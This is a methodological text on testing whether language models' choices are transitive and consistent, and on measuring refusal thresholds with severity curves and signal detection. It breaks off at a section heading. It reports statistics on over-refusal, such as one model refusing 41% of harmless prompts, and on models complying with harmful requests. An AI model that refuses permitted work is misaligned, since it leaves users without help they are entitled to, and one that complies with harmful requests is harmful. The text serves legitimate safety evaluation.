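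The choice of portfolio pairs also affects κ more than β. When Buchanan and Foster replaced the selected pairs with random ones, β changed by at most 12% in each of the seven open-weight models, while κ rose by 7% to 47%. If the formula were exactly right, neither would change. The algorithm had favoured pairs that were far apart, so the higher κ suggests that the logit gap grows more slowly than the difference in value. Return and risk explained 48% to 71% of the variation in the logit gaps for the random pairs, compared with 89% to 98% for the selected pairs.

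Buchanan and Foster fine-tuned one Llama model towards a β of 0.0045 and another towards 0.0001, which is almost neutral towards risk. They estimated the second model's β at 0.000087. They state that both targets lie within the 95% confidence intervals, but according to their standard errors, both lie just outside. The misses are small, at 1% of the target for the first model and 13% for the second, and may reflect imperfect training rather than a fault in the estimator.

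Taking a ratio does not correct for a prompt that changes the preference itself. Ministral 3 8B has the highest β in the table, but its estimate fell from 0.0114 to 0.0043 under both alternative wordings. Letting models reason before answering also lowered β to 0.0065 for Ministral and to 0.0050 for Llama 3.1 8B, but raised it for Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 3 8B.

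## Testing whether the choices follow one ordering

Fitting software returns a utility scale for almost any set of choices, even circular ones such as A over B, B over C and C over A. Researchers therefore test the choice probabilities directly to find out whether the choices follow an ordering. The tests are based on different explanations of why answers vary, so the same probabilities can pass one and fail another.

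### One ordering or several

The psychologist Amos Tversky ran the classic experiment in 1969. He offered people five gambles, two at a time, and showed each person every pair 20 times, mixed in with other choices (Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, *Transitivity of Preferences*, 2011). He counted one gamble as preferred to another if the person chose it more than half the time, then checked whether these majority preferences were transitive.

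In its general form, the test asks whether some ordering of the options satisfies

$$P(x \succ y) \ge \lambda \quad \text{whenever } x \text{ ranks above } y$$

Tversky's version sets λ at one half and treats any choice against the ordering as an error. A stricter test sets λ at 0.9, so a model passes only if its choices follow the ordering at least 90% of the time in every pair.

Published versions of the 90% test differ. The version in *Benchmarking Large Language Model Rationality Using Measurement Axioms* (Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober, 2026) requires only that if x beats y and y beats z at least 90% of the time, then x also beats z at least 90% of the time. A model that splits every pair 60 to 40 passes this version, because none of its choices reaches 90%, but fails the stricter one. The paper tested 20 open-weight models on gambles like Tversky's and found substantial violations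 of transitivity in many of them.

Regenwetter and colleagues argue that a person can fail Tversky's test without ever having circular preferences, because switching between consistent orderings can also make their majority choices circular. In their example, an academic adviser always prefers the closest meeting place but teaches in a different building on each of three days, so the adviser's ranking of the places changes with the day.

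Their alternative, the mixture test, asks whether the probabilities could come from someone who draws a complete ordering at random for each choice. If w_r is the probability of drawing ordering r, then

$$P(x \succ y) = \sum_{r:\, x \text{ above } y} w_r$$

Suppose x beats y 90% of the time and y beats z 90% of the time. Orderings that put y above x have a total probability of 10%, and so do orderings that put z above y. At least 80% of the probability must therefore belong to orderings that run x, y, z, so x must beat z at least 80% of the time. The general rule is the triangle inequality:

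$$P(x \succ y)+P(y \succ z)-P(x \succ z) \le 1$$

The condition must hold for every set of three options, no matter which is labelled x, y or z. The table shows all three tests applied to small cases.

| x over y | y over z | x over z | One ordering, 50% | One ordering, 90% | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.91 | Pass | Fail | Pass |
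| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.92 | Pass | Pass | Fail |

The first row fails the mixture test because every ordering in the mixture would have to put x above y and y above z, so x would always beat z, but it does so only half the time. The second row contains a cycle, but a mixture can produce it. In ten runs, a model could use x > y > z three times, y > z > x three times, z > x > y twice, and x > z > y and z > y > x once each. The third row comes from a Bradley–Terry scale. The mixture test becomes so strict when choices are nearly certain that the model in the last row fails it despite following one ordering at least 92% of the time.

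With up to five options, choice probabilities that satisfy the triangle inequality for every triple always fit some mixture of orderings. *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences* uses this fact to test people with damage to part of the frontal lobes. Their choices varied but still fitted a mixture of orderings. Regenwetter and colleagues reanalysed Tversky's data and more than 20 other studies of people and animals, and found violations of the triangle inequality only about as often as expected by chance.

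### Moral choices by five models

Wasson and colleagues applied all three tests to the choices they had measured from token probabilities, which were between moral violations. Each violation broke one of seven principles: physical care, emotional care, fairness, liberty, authority, loyalty or sanctity. They took the scenarios from an earlier study in which people had rated how wrong each one was. The scenarios formed six blocks, each with one violation per principle, ranging from severe (a boy sets traps to kill stray cats) to mild (a mayor calls a neighbouring town much better).

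Seven violations form 21 pairs. The study used five models, six blocks and two presentation orders, which produced 60 sets of 21 choice probabilities. The triangle inequality alone is not a sufficient test for a mixture of orderings when there are seven options, so a program searched for weights on all 5,040 possible orderings of the seven principles.

| Model | One ordering, 50% | One ordering, 90% | Mixture | Averaged choices pass the 50% and mixture tests |
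|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 10 of 12 | 6 of 12 | 5 of 12 | Yes |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 9 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | Yes |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 7 of 12 | 1 of 12 | 3 of 12 | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 | Yes |
| Llama 4 | 4 of 12 | 1 of 12 | 0 of 12 | No |
| All models | 36 of 60 | 8 of 60 | 13 of 60 | 4 of 5 |

Of the 60 sets, 36 passed the 50% test, far more than chance would predict. A model that decided each of the 21 pairs by a single coin toss would produce a ranking only 0.24% of the time. In 15 of the 24 sets that failed, only one of the 35 triples of principles was circular, so reversing the majority in a single pair would have produced a ranking.

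Counting circular triples can mislead, as Regenwetter and colleagues point out, because a single odd choice can create many of them. In a ranking of 102 options, reversing one pair creates one circular triple if the two options are two places apart, but 100 if they are at opposite ends.

The pass rates also overstate how often the models had a moral ranking. When Wasson and colleagues swapped the order of the two violations in every pair, the ranking or the set of circular triples changed in 26 of 30 cases. In the fifth block, Llama 4 ranked sanctity worst and loyalty least bad in one order, and loyalty worst and sanctity least bad in the other. The two rankings disagree on 20 of the 21 pairs, so Llama 4 favoured the same position both times in those pairs. Both sets of choices pass the 50% test, although position decided nearly all of them.

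The mixture results are harder to interpret because a pass or a fail doesn't show how close the result was. At least three of the eight sets that passed the 90% test failed the mixture test, like the last row of the table of small cases. Some of the 47 failures may therefore be tiny departures by models that were nearly certain of every choice. DeepSeek, by contrast, usually followed one ordering but never decisively enough to pass the 90% test.

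All five models answered without reasoning first. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) cites a study by Tak and colleagues in which models that used extra reasoning tokens violated the axioms of rational choice less often, so models that reason might do better on these tests.

### How averaging creates a ranking

Wasson and colleagues then averaged each model's 12 probabilities for every pair of principles and repeated the tests. Four of the five models now passed both the 50% test and the mixture test, including Gemini, which had failed the mixture test in all 12 separate sets. These four models ranked the principles in nearly the same order, with physical care first and loyalty last. Someone who saw only the averages would conclude that four companies' models share a moral hierarchy.

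A small invented example shows how this can happen.

| | x over y | y over z | x over z | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First presentation order | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.2 | Cycle, fails all three tests |
| Second presentation order | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1.0 | Opposite cycle, fails all three tests |
| Average | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | Ranking x, y, z, passes the 50% and mixture tests |

The left side of the triangle inequality must lie between 0 and 1. The lower limit comes from applying the inequality to the options in reverse. The left side is 1.6 in the first order and −0.4 in the second. Averaging the probabilities gives 0.6, which is well inside the limits, because the opposite errors cancel. The averaged probabilities therefore show a weak preference that neither set of choices followed.

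If every separate set of choices is a mixture of orderings, their average is too, so it must pass the mixture test. A failure on averaged data, as with Llama 4, therefore proves that at least one of the separate sets fails. A pass is only weak evidence that the separate sets pass, because the average can pass even when some of them fail.

An average of sets of choices that each follow an ordering can pass or fail the 50% test. Wasson and colleagues give an example in which the probabilities of choosing x over y, y over z and x over z are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.9 in one set, and 0.2, 0.9 and 0 in another. Each set follows an ordering, but the averages of 0.55, 0.75 and 0.45 are circular, with x preferred to y, y to z, and z to x.

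For Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok, the averaged ranking does not match the ranking from any single set. Wasson and colleagues state that this is also true of GPT-5.2, but in their detailed results its averaged ranking matches the one it gave in both orders of the fourth block. The agreement between models may also come partly from the scenarios. In every block, people had rated the physical-care violation as more wrong than the loyalty violation, so models that judged only severity would tend to put those two principles in the same places.

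Some averaging is legitimate, because correcting for position requires combining the two presentation orders. The scenarios differ between blocks, so a change of ranking from one block to another need not be an error. Wasson and colleagues averaged over blocks and orders together, so their results do not show how much of the disorder would remain after correcting for position within each block. An investigator can find out by averaging the log-odds of the two orders for each pair and testing each block separately.

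### Several orderings as an explanation

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) propose in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* that circular choices arise because a model holds several consistent orderings and uses different ones on different occasions. They gave seven open-weight models four tasks with 50 items each. The models chose the funnier of two jokes, the person a self-driving car should sacrifice, the larger of two cities, and the isotope with the longer half-life. Each model saw all 1,225 pairs in each task, in four wordings and both orders, several times.

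They first tested a condition called strong stochastic transitivity. If x beats y and y beats z, each at least half the time, then

$$P(x \succ z) \ge \max\{P(x \succ y),\,P(y \succ z)\}$$

Suppose x beats y at least half the time, and y beats z at least half the time. Strong stochastic transitivity requires x to beat z at least as often as the higher of those two rates. As *Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026) explains, this follows if choice probabilities depend only on distances along one scale, since the distance from x to z is at least as large as either of the other two. Weak stochastic transitivity, Tversky's condition, requires only that x beat z at least half the time. Chawla and colleagues measured how far the probabilities fell short of the strong condition and compared this with the shortfall in choices simulated from a single scale.

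The shortfall was larger than in the simulations for every model and task, even with the wording and order held constant. GPT-OSS 20B, for example, preferred to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete. The excess over the simulations was typically about 9 percentage points for OLMo 3 7B on the self-driving car dilemmas. It was only 0.02 points for Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations, which is statistically significant but too small to matter.

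Chawla and colleagues go too far in concluding that no single utility, however noisy, can explain the choices, because the strong condition assumes equal noise for every item. The Thurstone model in *Utility Engineering* gives each outcome its own variance, so it can violate the condition with one fixed scale. Suppose x, y and z have means of 1, 0 and −0.5 and variances of 0.5, 0.5 and 8.5. Then x beats y 84% of the time and y beats z 57% of the time. The strong condition requires x to beat z at least 84% of the time, but z's variance is so large that x beats it only 69% of the time.

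They next fitted a mixture of Bradley–Terry scales. For each choice, the model draws scale k with probability π_k. It then tosses a coin with probability α_k, and otherwise follows the scale:

$$P(x \succ y)=\sum_k \pi_k\left[\frac{\alpha_k}{2}+\frac{1-\alpha_k}{1+\exp(-(u_{xk}-u_{yk}))}\right]$$

To check whether the extra scales were just fitting noise, they hid a fifth of the pairs at a time and predicted them from the rest. In most cases, the mixture, with up to five scales, predicted the hidden pairs at least as well as a single scale did, with the largest gains for the car dilemmas and the half-lives.

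This is good evidence that one ordinary Bradley–Terry scale leaves out something predictable, but weaker evidence that the missing part is a set of competing values. In eight of the 28 combinations of model and task, the fit produced a single scale, even though the choices there also violated the strong condition. Multiple scales also appeared where values play no role. DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver third among the 50 cities on two of its scales and 41st on its main one, which suggests confusion about Denver's population.

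The weak mixture result in Wasson and colleagues' study does not directly contradict these predictions. Wasson and colleagues tested whether any mixture reproduces the probabilities exactly, while Chawla and colleagues tested whether a mixture predicts better than one scale. A mixture can predict better without matching the probabilities exactly. Every mixture of Bradley–Terry scales satisfies the triangle inequality, so this model could not exactly reproduce any of the 47 sets that failed the mixture test.

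Chawla and colleagues kept wordings and option orders separate when they tested the strong condition but combined them when they fitted the scales, which may also have helped the mixture fit the data. Some of the "orderings" could therefore be responses to a particular wording or position. The data also don't show a model following an ordering, because each call yields only one choice. A model that splits every pair evenly may be indifferent throughout, or it may use one ordering half the time and its exact reverse the other half. Chawla and colleagues suggest looking for independent evidence in the models' reasoning texts or internal activity.

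### Dollar values that do not add up

A model can rank options consistently and still be inconsistent about how much better one is than another. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) tested this with prices. They gave six models a one- or two-sentence description of a user, such as someone who mainly wants a low fare, and asked about flights, apartments and hotels that the user might choose. The answers are the models' judgments of another person's preferences.

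One type of question asked for the most the user would pay for an item. Another gave two items with their prices and asked how much the second price would have to change to make the user indifferent between them. Suppose a model answers that the user would pay up to $400 for one flight, priced at $220, and up to $500 for another, priced at $360. The first flight is then worth $180 more to the user than its price, and the second $140 more, so the model should answer that the second price would have to fall by $40.

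Ford and colleagues asked each model 300 questions, 15 times each. They divided the questions into nine groups by product and user, then looked for dollar values for the items that would reproduce the model's average answers in each group. They let each item have any value and assumed only that a dollar of price always counts as a dollar. For five models, no set of values fit the answers in any of the nine groups, and for Qwen 3.6 27B, none fit in four of them.

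With enough repeats, a test will reject exact equality over even trivial differences, so the size of the misfit matters more. The typical error after the best fit was 2% to 6% of the price for flights and apartments, and 19% to 45% for hotels. These errors are not directly comparable, because the fit had 19 or 21 adjustable values for flights and apartments but only three for hotels.

Answers to the two types of question differed significantly in 42% to 88% of comparisons, depending on the model. In 2% to 12.5%, the answers clearly favoured opposite items, so a shopping assistant that relied on one type of question would buy a different flight or room from one that relied on the other. Ford and colleagues did not ask people the same questions, so the audit cannot show whether the models are less consistent than the users they act for.

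### When an inferior option changes the odds

Preference strength can also change with the menu, as it did when Buchanan and Foster added an inferior third portfolio. If D is the resulting change in the log-odds between the original two, their index is

$$I = \frac{2}{1+\exp(|D|)}$$

Luce's axiom requires an index of 1. GPT-4o averaged 0.30, Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 0.50 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite averaged 0.80. For a single menu, these scores would mean that the odds changed by factors of about 5.6, 3 and 1.5, respectively. Sampling noise also makes the two measurements differ, so the scores are somewhat too low for the models that Buchanan and Foster had to sample.

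The orderings themselves were much more consistent. For 11 of the 12 models, when the model preferred one portfolio to a second and the second to a third, it also preferred the first to the third at least 95% of the time. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the figure was 86%.

A mixture of fixed orderings does not explain the shift either. If every ordering puts the inferior portfolio below the other two, adding it never changes which portfolio comes first, so the odds between the original two should stay the same. The longer menu must change how the model evaluates the portfolios or responds to their positions. Buchanan and Foster favour position bias as the explanation and describe the two problems as strongly related, but the correlation between the two indices is only about 0.24 across their twelve models. Gemma 2 9B, for example, has little position bias but scores just 0.33 when the third portfolio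 is added.

### Why fitted scales look more coherent

*Utility Engineering* found cycles in fewer than 1% of triples for its largest models, while 24 of Wasson and colleagues' 60 sets failed even the 50% test. Much of this gap arises because a set fails if any of its 35 triples is circular. Only 39 of the 2,100 triples in the 60 sets were circular, or 1.9%. If each triple independently had that chance of being circular, about half the sets would fail. The 500 outcomes in *Utility Engineering* form 20.7 million triples, so even a 0.1% cycle rate would produce about 20,000 cycles, and the outcomes would fail under the same rule.

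Pooling the two option orders widens the gap between the studies' results. *Utility Engineering* combined both orders before it fitted the scale, and Buchanan and Foster corrected for position before they checked transitivity. Wasson and colleagues tested each order separately, so position bias counts as inconsistency in their results. Testing this way fairly describes what a user experiences, since a user sees the options in only one order, but it is a poor measure of whether the model has an underlying ranking apart from the bias.

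The items also differ. The outcomes in *Utility Engineering* range from a kayak to an asteroid impact, whereas the human ratings of the seven violations in each of Wasson and colleagues' blocks lie within about one point of each other on a five-point scale. The low cycle rate is therefore a poor guide to how consistently a model will choose between options of similar value. Measuring that consistency requires running the tests on such options.

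## Measuring a refusal threshold

A refusal rate is the probability that a model refuses a request rather than answering it, so evaluators can estimate it with the same methods they use for other choice probabilities. To find a threshold, they also need a set of requests ordered by severity and a rule for deciding which responses count as refusals.

### What counts as a refusal

Many answers fall between a flat refusal and full compliance. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) sent 200 harmful requests to each of 16 models. They labelled each answer by what it delivered, because an answer may begin with a refusal and then provide the material anyway. The models complied fully in 17% of cases and partially in 4%. In 77% they did not deliver what the user asked for, and a safety filter blocked the remaining 2%.

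About 39% of the non-compliant answers gave a safe alternative, such as general information instead of instructions. The refusal rate for the same set of answers therefore varies widely depending on the rule for what counts as a refusal.

| Rule | Refusal rate |
|---|---|
| Non-compliance without a safe alternative | about 47% |
| All non-compliance | 77% |
| All non-compliance, partial compliance and blocked requests | 83% |

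Which answers count as refusals depends on the purpose of the measurement. An evaluator who wants to know whether a model produces harmful material can group safe alternatives with refusals. Someone who studies how often a model refuses harmless requests may also want to count partial answers as refusals, because the user did not get everything they asked for.

If the threshold is meant to describe the model alone, requests blocked by the provider's classifier have to be counted separately from the model's own refusals. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) tested Claude Opus 5 on OR-Bench-Hard, a set of harmless requests that look dangerous. The classifier blocked 17.4% of the requests and the model itself refused another 6.2%, so the classifier accounted for nearly three quarters of the apparent refusals.

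Counting clarifying questions as refusals can change the rate even more. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, sorted answers into six types: compliance, refusal, clarifying questions, safe help, following higher-priority instructions, and treating quoted text as material rather than as instructions. About a third of the answers were clarifying questions and about a sixth were refusals, so counting both as refusals would have roughly tripled the rate.

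Safe help is hard to label reliably. Of the 27 answers that a human rater labelled safe help, Gupta and Tanwisuth's automated judge gave the same label to only five. It labelled 15 of the others compliance and six refusal. An evaluator can reduce the effect of this problem by keeping the detailed labels and reporting the rate under more than one rule, though disagreement between judges is a separate source of variation.

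The format of the request also affects how often models refuse. In *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025), models refused harmless tasks more often when the prompt did not insist on an answer. Under the least insistent wording, Llama 2 13B refused 74% of requests to judge offensiveness. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) reports that requiring a multiple-choice letter makes models less likely to refuse questions about hazardous knowledge. Forced-choice prompts are therefore a poor way to measure refusals, although they work well for preferences.

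### Estimating the refusal rate

The simplest method is to count refusals over repeated answers. With an open-weight model that answers without reasoning first, an evaluator can instead add up the probabilities of known refusal phrases. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, did this with a fixed list S:

$$P_{\text{refuse}}(x)=\sum_{y \in S}\ \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

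Here x is the prompt, y is a phrase of T tokens, and each factor is the probability of the next token given the prompt and the earlier part of the phrase.

Long phrases get low probabilities because each extra token multiplies the result by a number below 1. The sentence "I'm sorry, but I cannot fulfill this request" has about ten tokens. If the model gives each one a probability of 90%, the whole sentence has a probability of about 35%. Much of the other 65% may belong to refusals that end differently, such as "I'm sorry, but I cannot help with that". The sum also misses any refusal whose wording is not on the list.

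Short openings reduce both problems but can introduce others. Lu and colleagues' list includes "No,", which can also begin a full answer to a question such as "Is it safe to mix bleach and ammonia?" If a list contains both "I cannot" and "I cannot help", the sum counts the second phrase twice, because the probability of "I cannot" already includes it.

Lu and colleagues reasonably treat the sum as an indirect sign of how highly refusals rank among a model's possible answers. When they trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open-weight model, to refuse toxic requests, the sum rose to about 10% even for ordinary prompts, such as one about how hurricanes form. Such a change is easy to miss in a handful of sampled answers. But training can also change how a model words its refusals, so some of the change in the sum may come from phrases joining or leaving the list.

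Using a single opening token to identify refusals avoids the length problem. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* uses "I" for Llama 3.1 8B, and "I" or "As" for Qwen3-8B. In a check of ten sampled answers per prompt for Llama and eight for Qwen, these tokens opened the large majority of refusals and almost no compliant answers. The method would fail for a model that begins helpful answers with "I can help with that", so an evaluator has to repeat the check for every new model.

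### Bounding rare compliance

If a model refuses a request 20 times out of 20, its observed compliance rate is zero, but its true rate may be well above that. A model that complies with probability p refuses n times in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. The highest compliance rate that would still produce such a run 5% of the time is

$$p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}$$

For 20 refusals, this limit is 13.9%. The Wilson interval's upper limit is slightly higher, at 16%, because the interval splits its 5% allowance for error between its two ends.

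| Refusals in a row | Highest plausible compliance rate |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

When a model refuses every attempt in a long run, the upper limit on its compliance rate is about 3 divided by the number of attempts. Showing that a model complies less than once in a thousand attempts therefore takes about 3,000 consecutive refusals.

Pooling results from many requests gives a tighter limit on the average compliance rate but not on the rate for each request. Suppose an evaluator sends 200 requests 20 times each and the model refuses all 4,000 times. The average compliance rate is then very likely below 0.075%. But if the model complies with one of those requests 14% of the time and never with the others, the average is still only 0.07%, and an attacker would need only that one request.

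Labelling errors matter most when compliance is rare. If a judge model mistakes 1% of refusals for compliance, 300 refusals will produce about three false reports, so a person should read every answer that the judge labels compliant. This check won't find compliant answers that the judge labels as refusals. If the judge misses half of the compliant answers, the upper limit on the compliance rate should be twice the calculated one.

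### Fitting a severity curve

To locate a threshold, an evaluator writes requests at several levels of severity and measures the refusal rate at each. People should rank the requests by severity before anyone sees the model's answers. If the evaluator ordered them by how often the model refuses, the refusal rate would rise with the ranking however the model behaved.

The usual S-shaped curve is

$$P(s)=g+\frac{h-g}{1+\exp(-k(s-m))}$$

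where s is the severity level, g is the floor, h is the ceiling, m is the midpoint and k is the slope. The floor is the refusal rate for harmless requests, and the ceiling is the rate for the most severe ones. If the floor is 0 and the ceiling is 1, the model refuses half the time at the midpoint, so m is the threshold.

Suppose we sample a model 20 times at each of five levels, and it refuses 0, 1, 6, 15 and 20 times. With the floor at 0 and the ceiling at 1, the curve that makes these counts most likely has a midpoint of 3.4 and a slope of 2.3.

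| Severity level | Refusals out of 20 | Observed rate | Fitted rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0% | 0.4% |
| 2 | 1 | 5% | 4% |
| 3 | 6 | 30% | 28% |
| 4 | 15 | 75% | 80% |
| 5 | 20 | 100% | 97% |

The 95% interval for the threshold runs from about 3.1 to 3.7. The slope is less certain, with an interval from about 1.4 to 3.2. A slope of 2.3 means each additional level multiplies the odds of refusal by about ten, so the refusal rate climbs from 10% to 90% over roughly two levels.

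The levels rank the requests but don't measure the distance between them. The threshold of 3.4 falls between the third and fourth requests on this ladder. A second model with a threshold of 2.4 on the same ladder refuses milder requests, but the gap of one level has no meaning outside the ladder.

Answers near the threshold are the most informative, as are those for close pairs on a utility scale. After a rough first round, an evaluator should therefore use most of the remaining calls on levels 3 and 4, and write new requests that fall between them. Requests near the threshold can be hard to find in existing collections. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* started with 7,664 prompts from public benchmarks and ended with only 9 to 144 per model that drew both refusals and compliance.

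The extreme levels are still necessary for estimating the floor and ceiling. Twenty refusals out of 20 at level 5 are compatible with a ceiling as low as 86%. A lower ceiling also moves the midpoint away from the level at which the model refuses 50% of the time. If refusals levelled off at 60%, the model would refuse 30% of the time at the midpoint and, at the slope in the example, would not reach 50% until 0.7 levels higher. A report should therefore state which of the two levels it calls the threshold. Estimating the floor, ceiling, midpoint and slope from five levels leaves almost no way to test the fit, so an evaluator who suspects a floor or ceiling needs more levels.

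Such plateaus do occur. *RefusalBench* (2025) measured how often models declined to answer questions when the source material had flaws of low, medium or high severity. The refusal rate rose by 47 percentage points on average from low to medium. On the part of the benchmark with several documents per question, GPT-4o's rate then rose by only one point from medium to high. These refusals concern unreliable evidence rather than harm, but a curve for harmful requests could flatten in the same way. On another part of the benchmark, GPT-4o already refused 63% of the time at low severity, so its 50% point was below the lowest level tested.

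### What the slope mixes together

A shallow curve can mean that a model's decision about each request is highly random, or that the model treats each request consistently but treats requests at the same level differently. Suppose half of a model's answers to level 3 requests are refusals. The model may refuse every level 3 request half the time, or it may always refuse half of those requests and always answer the others. A user who repeats a refused request has a good chance of getting an answer in the first case but no chance in the second.

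An evaluator can separate the two by giving each request its own deviation d_i from its nominal level:

$$P_i(s)=\frac{1}{1+\exp(-k(s+d_i-m))}$$

The spread of the deviations describes differences between requests, and k describes the randomness within each one. If k were 6 and the deviations had a standard deviation of 0.7 levels, the average curve would have a slope of about 2.3, the same as in the example. The model would then be far more predictable on any one request than the average curve suggests.

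Estimating how far individual requests deviate from the refusal rate at their level requires several requests per level and several answers to each. If every request at a level had a true refusal rate of 50%, most would be refused between 6 and 14 times in 20 answers. Counts clustered at 0 and 20 would show that the requests have different refusal rates.

The two simplest designs cannot make this distinction. If the 20 answers at each level come from 20 different requests, sampling noise cannot be separated from differences between requests. If they come from one request repeated 20 times, the curve depends on which five requests the evaluator chose, and the interval from 3.1 to 3.7 does not include that uncertainty. Slopes, like decisiveness scores, are comparable only at the same temperature.

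### Whether severity is one dimension

An evaluator who fits a single curve assumes that severity alone determines how often the model refuses, but the subject of a request may also matter. In Li and colleagues' data, models failed to comply with 95% of requests about violent crimes but only 47% of requests for specialised advice in fields such as medicine and law. The gap may reflect severity, since the requests about violent crimes are probably worse. To find out, an evaluator could have people rate the severity of requests from both categories on one scale, then fit a separate curve to each category. If the curves differ at equal ratings, the evaluator needs a separate threshold for each category.

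A ladder can also miss the threshold. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) used a five-level ladder for OLMo-3 7B, an open-weight model, with similarly worded requests of increasingly harmful intent. An illustrative ladder runs from setting a monthly budget, through keeping cash deposits below the reporting threshold, to laundering the proceeds of an illegal sale. From the lowest level to the highest, OLMo-3 refused 0%, 17%, 0%, 17% and 17% of the time.

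The observed refusal rate does not reach 50% at any of the five levels tested. Fitting software would still report a 50% threshold near level 9, because the best-fitting curve with a floor of 0 and a ceiling of 1 crosses 50% there. The result to report is that the model did not reach the threshold within the range tested, and even that is uncertain if the samples were small. A rate of 17% could be one refusal in six attempts, and a model with a true refusal rate of 50% would refuse at most once in six attempts 11% of the time.

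In a separate test, OLMo-3 did refuse 62 of 100 harmful requests. Reblitz-Richardson's explanation is that its refusals depend more on surface signs of harm than on the severity of the user's intent, and the ladder was designed to keep those signs similar across requests. Llama 3.1 8B, by contrast, refused nine of ten requests with harmful intent. The ladder is a fair test of sensitivity to intent, but a threshold measured on it would be a poor guide to how OLMo-3 responds to openly violent wording.

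### Separating discriminability from the criterion

A model that refuses more unsafe requests than another may be better at recognising them, or it may refuse more requests of every kind. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people detect faint signals, separates these two explanations. It assumes that each request produces an impression of harmfulness that varies around a typical value, much as in Thurstone's model. The typical value is higher for unsafe requests than for safe ones, and the model refuses whenever the impression exceeds a cut-off.

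The hit rate H is the share of unsafe requests that the model refuses, and the false-alarm rate F is the share of safe requests that it refuses. If z converts a proportion into the matching point on the standard normal curve, then

$$d'=z(H)-z(F), \qquad c=-\tfrac{1}{2}\left[z(H)+z(F)\right]$$

Discriminability, d', is the distance between the typical safe and unsafe impressions. The criterion, c, is the position of the cut-off relative to the midpoint between them, so a lower c means the model refuses more readily.

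| | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90% | 10% | 2.56 | 0 |
| Model B | 97% | 25% | 2.56 | −0.60 |
| Model C | 97% | 10% | 3.16 | −0.30 |

Model B complies with 3% of unsafe requests, compared with 10% for Model A, but it separates safe from unsafe requests no better than A does. It is more likely to refuse both kinds, and it refuses a quarter of the safe ones. Model C also complies with 3% of unsafe requests but refuses no more safe requests than A, so its d' is higher. An evaluator who tested only unsafe requests could not tell B from C.

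Error rates show that models differ in both criterion and discriminability. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) reports almost no correlation (−0.03) across 21 open-weight models between how often a model refused harmless prompts and how often it produced unsafe content. If models differed only in their criterion, the correlation would be negative, because more cautious models would refuse more harmless prompts and produce unsafe content less often. If they differed only in discriminability, it would be positive. Airavata, a 7-billion-parameter Indian model, refused 41% of harmless prompts and still produced unsafe content for 12% of harmful ones, while Qwen 2.5 7B had rates below 1% for both errors.

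The same separation applies to refusals unrelated to harm. *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?* (2025) measures how well a model's refusals of factual questions track its errors, separately from how often it refuses.

### What system prompts change

Gupta and Tanwisuth used d' and c to test how an operator's safety instructions affect a model. They wrote system prompts in eight families, each with a different priority, such as answering directly, refusing harmful requests, asking for clarification or offering safe help. Each family had a vague version, an explicit version and a more detailed version that told the model what to do in uncertain cases. They worded each version three ways, which made 72 prompts, and tested these on 13 models with the same user requests.

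The prompts mainly moved the criterion. It averaged 0.55 under prompts that favoured answering and 0.30 under prompts that favoured refusing, and it shifted in the same direction in all 13 models. For a model with the average d' of about 2.4, this shift would raise refusals of unsafe requests from 74% to 81% and refusals of safe requests from 4% to 7%. More detailed instructions also lowered the criterion, from 0.51 for the vague versions to 0.36 for the most detailed, but did not significantly change d'.

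The prompt family had a small effect on discriminability. The average d' was 2.46 under the answering prompts and 2.25 under prompts that asked the model to rely on sufficient evidence. This difference may not reflect better or worse recognition of harm, because the formulas assume that impressions of safe and unsafe requests vary equally. If unsafe impressions varied 1.5 times as much as safe ones and their averages were 2.5 apart, moving the cut-off so that false alarms rose from 10% to 25% would lower the calculated d' from 2.09 to 1.89, even though the impressions had not changed.

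The definition of refusal also affects these results. Gupta and Tanwisuth counted any answer short of a refusal as a failure to refuse, including clarifying questions and safe help. A model that answers an unsafe request with a harmless alternative therefore has a lower hit rate, and a prompt that encourages such alternatives can seem to make the model more permissive. They measured how well outright refusals separate safe from unsafe requests, which is narrower than how well the model recognises danger.

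The rankings of individual models need more caution than the effects of the prompts. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest d', at 4.08, followed by GPT-6 Astra at 3.14, but Gupta and Tanwisuth tested the three commercial models on only 28 to 30 requests each, compared with 850 for each of the ten open-weight models. Because the researchers added pseudo-counts to keep d' finite, a perfect model's score depends on the sample size. One answer to each of 8 unsafe and 20 safe requests gives a d' of at most 3.6, while 600 unsafe and 250 safe requests allow up to 6.0.

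They also ran the open-weight models at temperature zero, collecting one answer for each combination of request and system prompt. The hit rates for these models are therefore calculated across different requests and do not show how firmly a model refuses any single request.

### Chance refusals in real conversations

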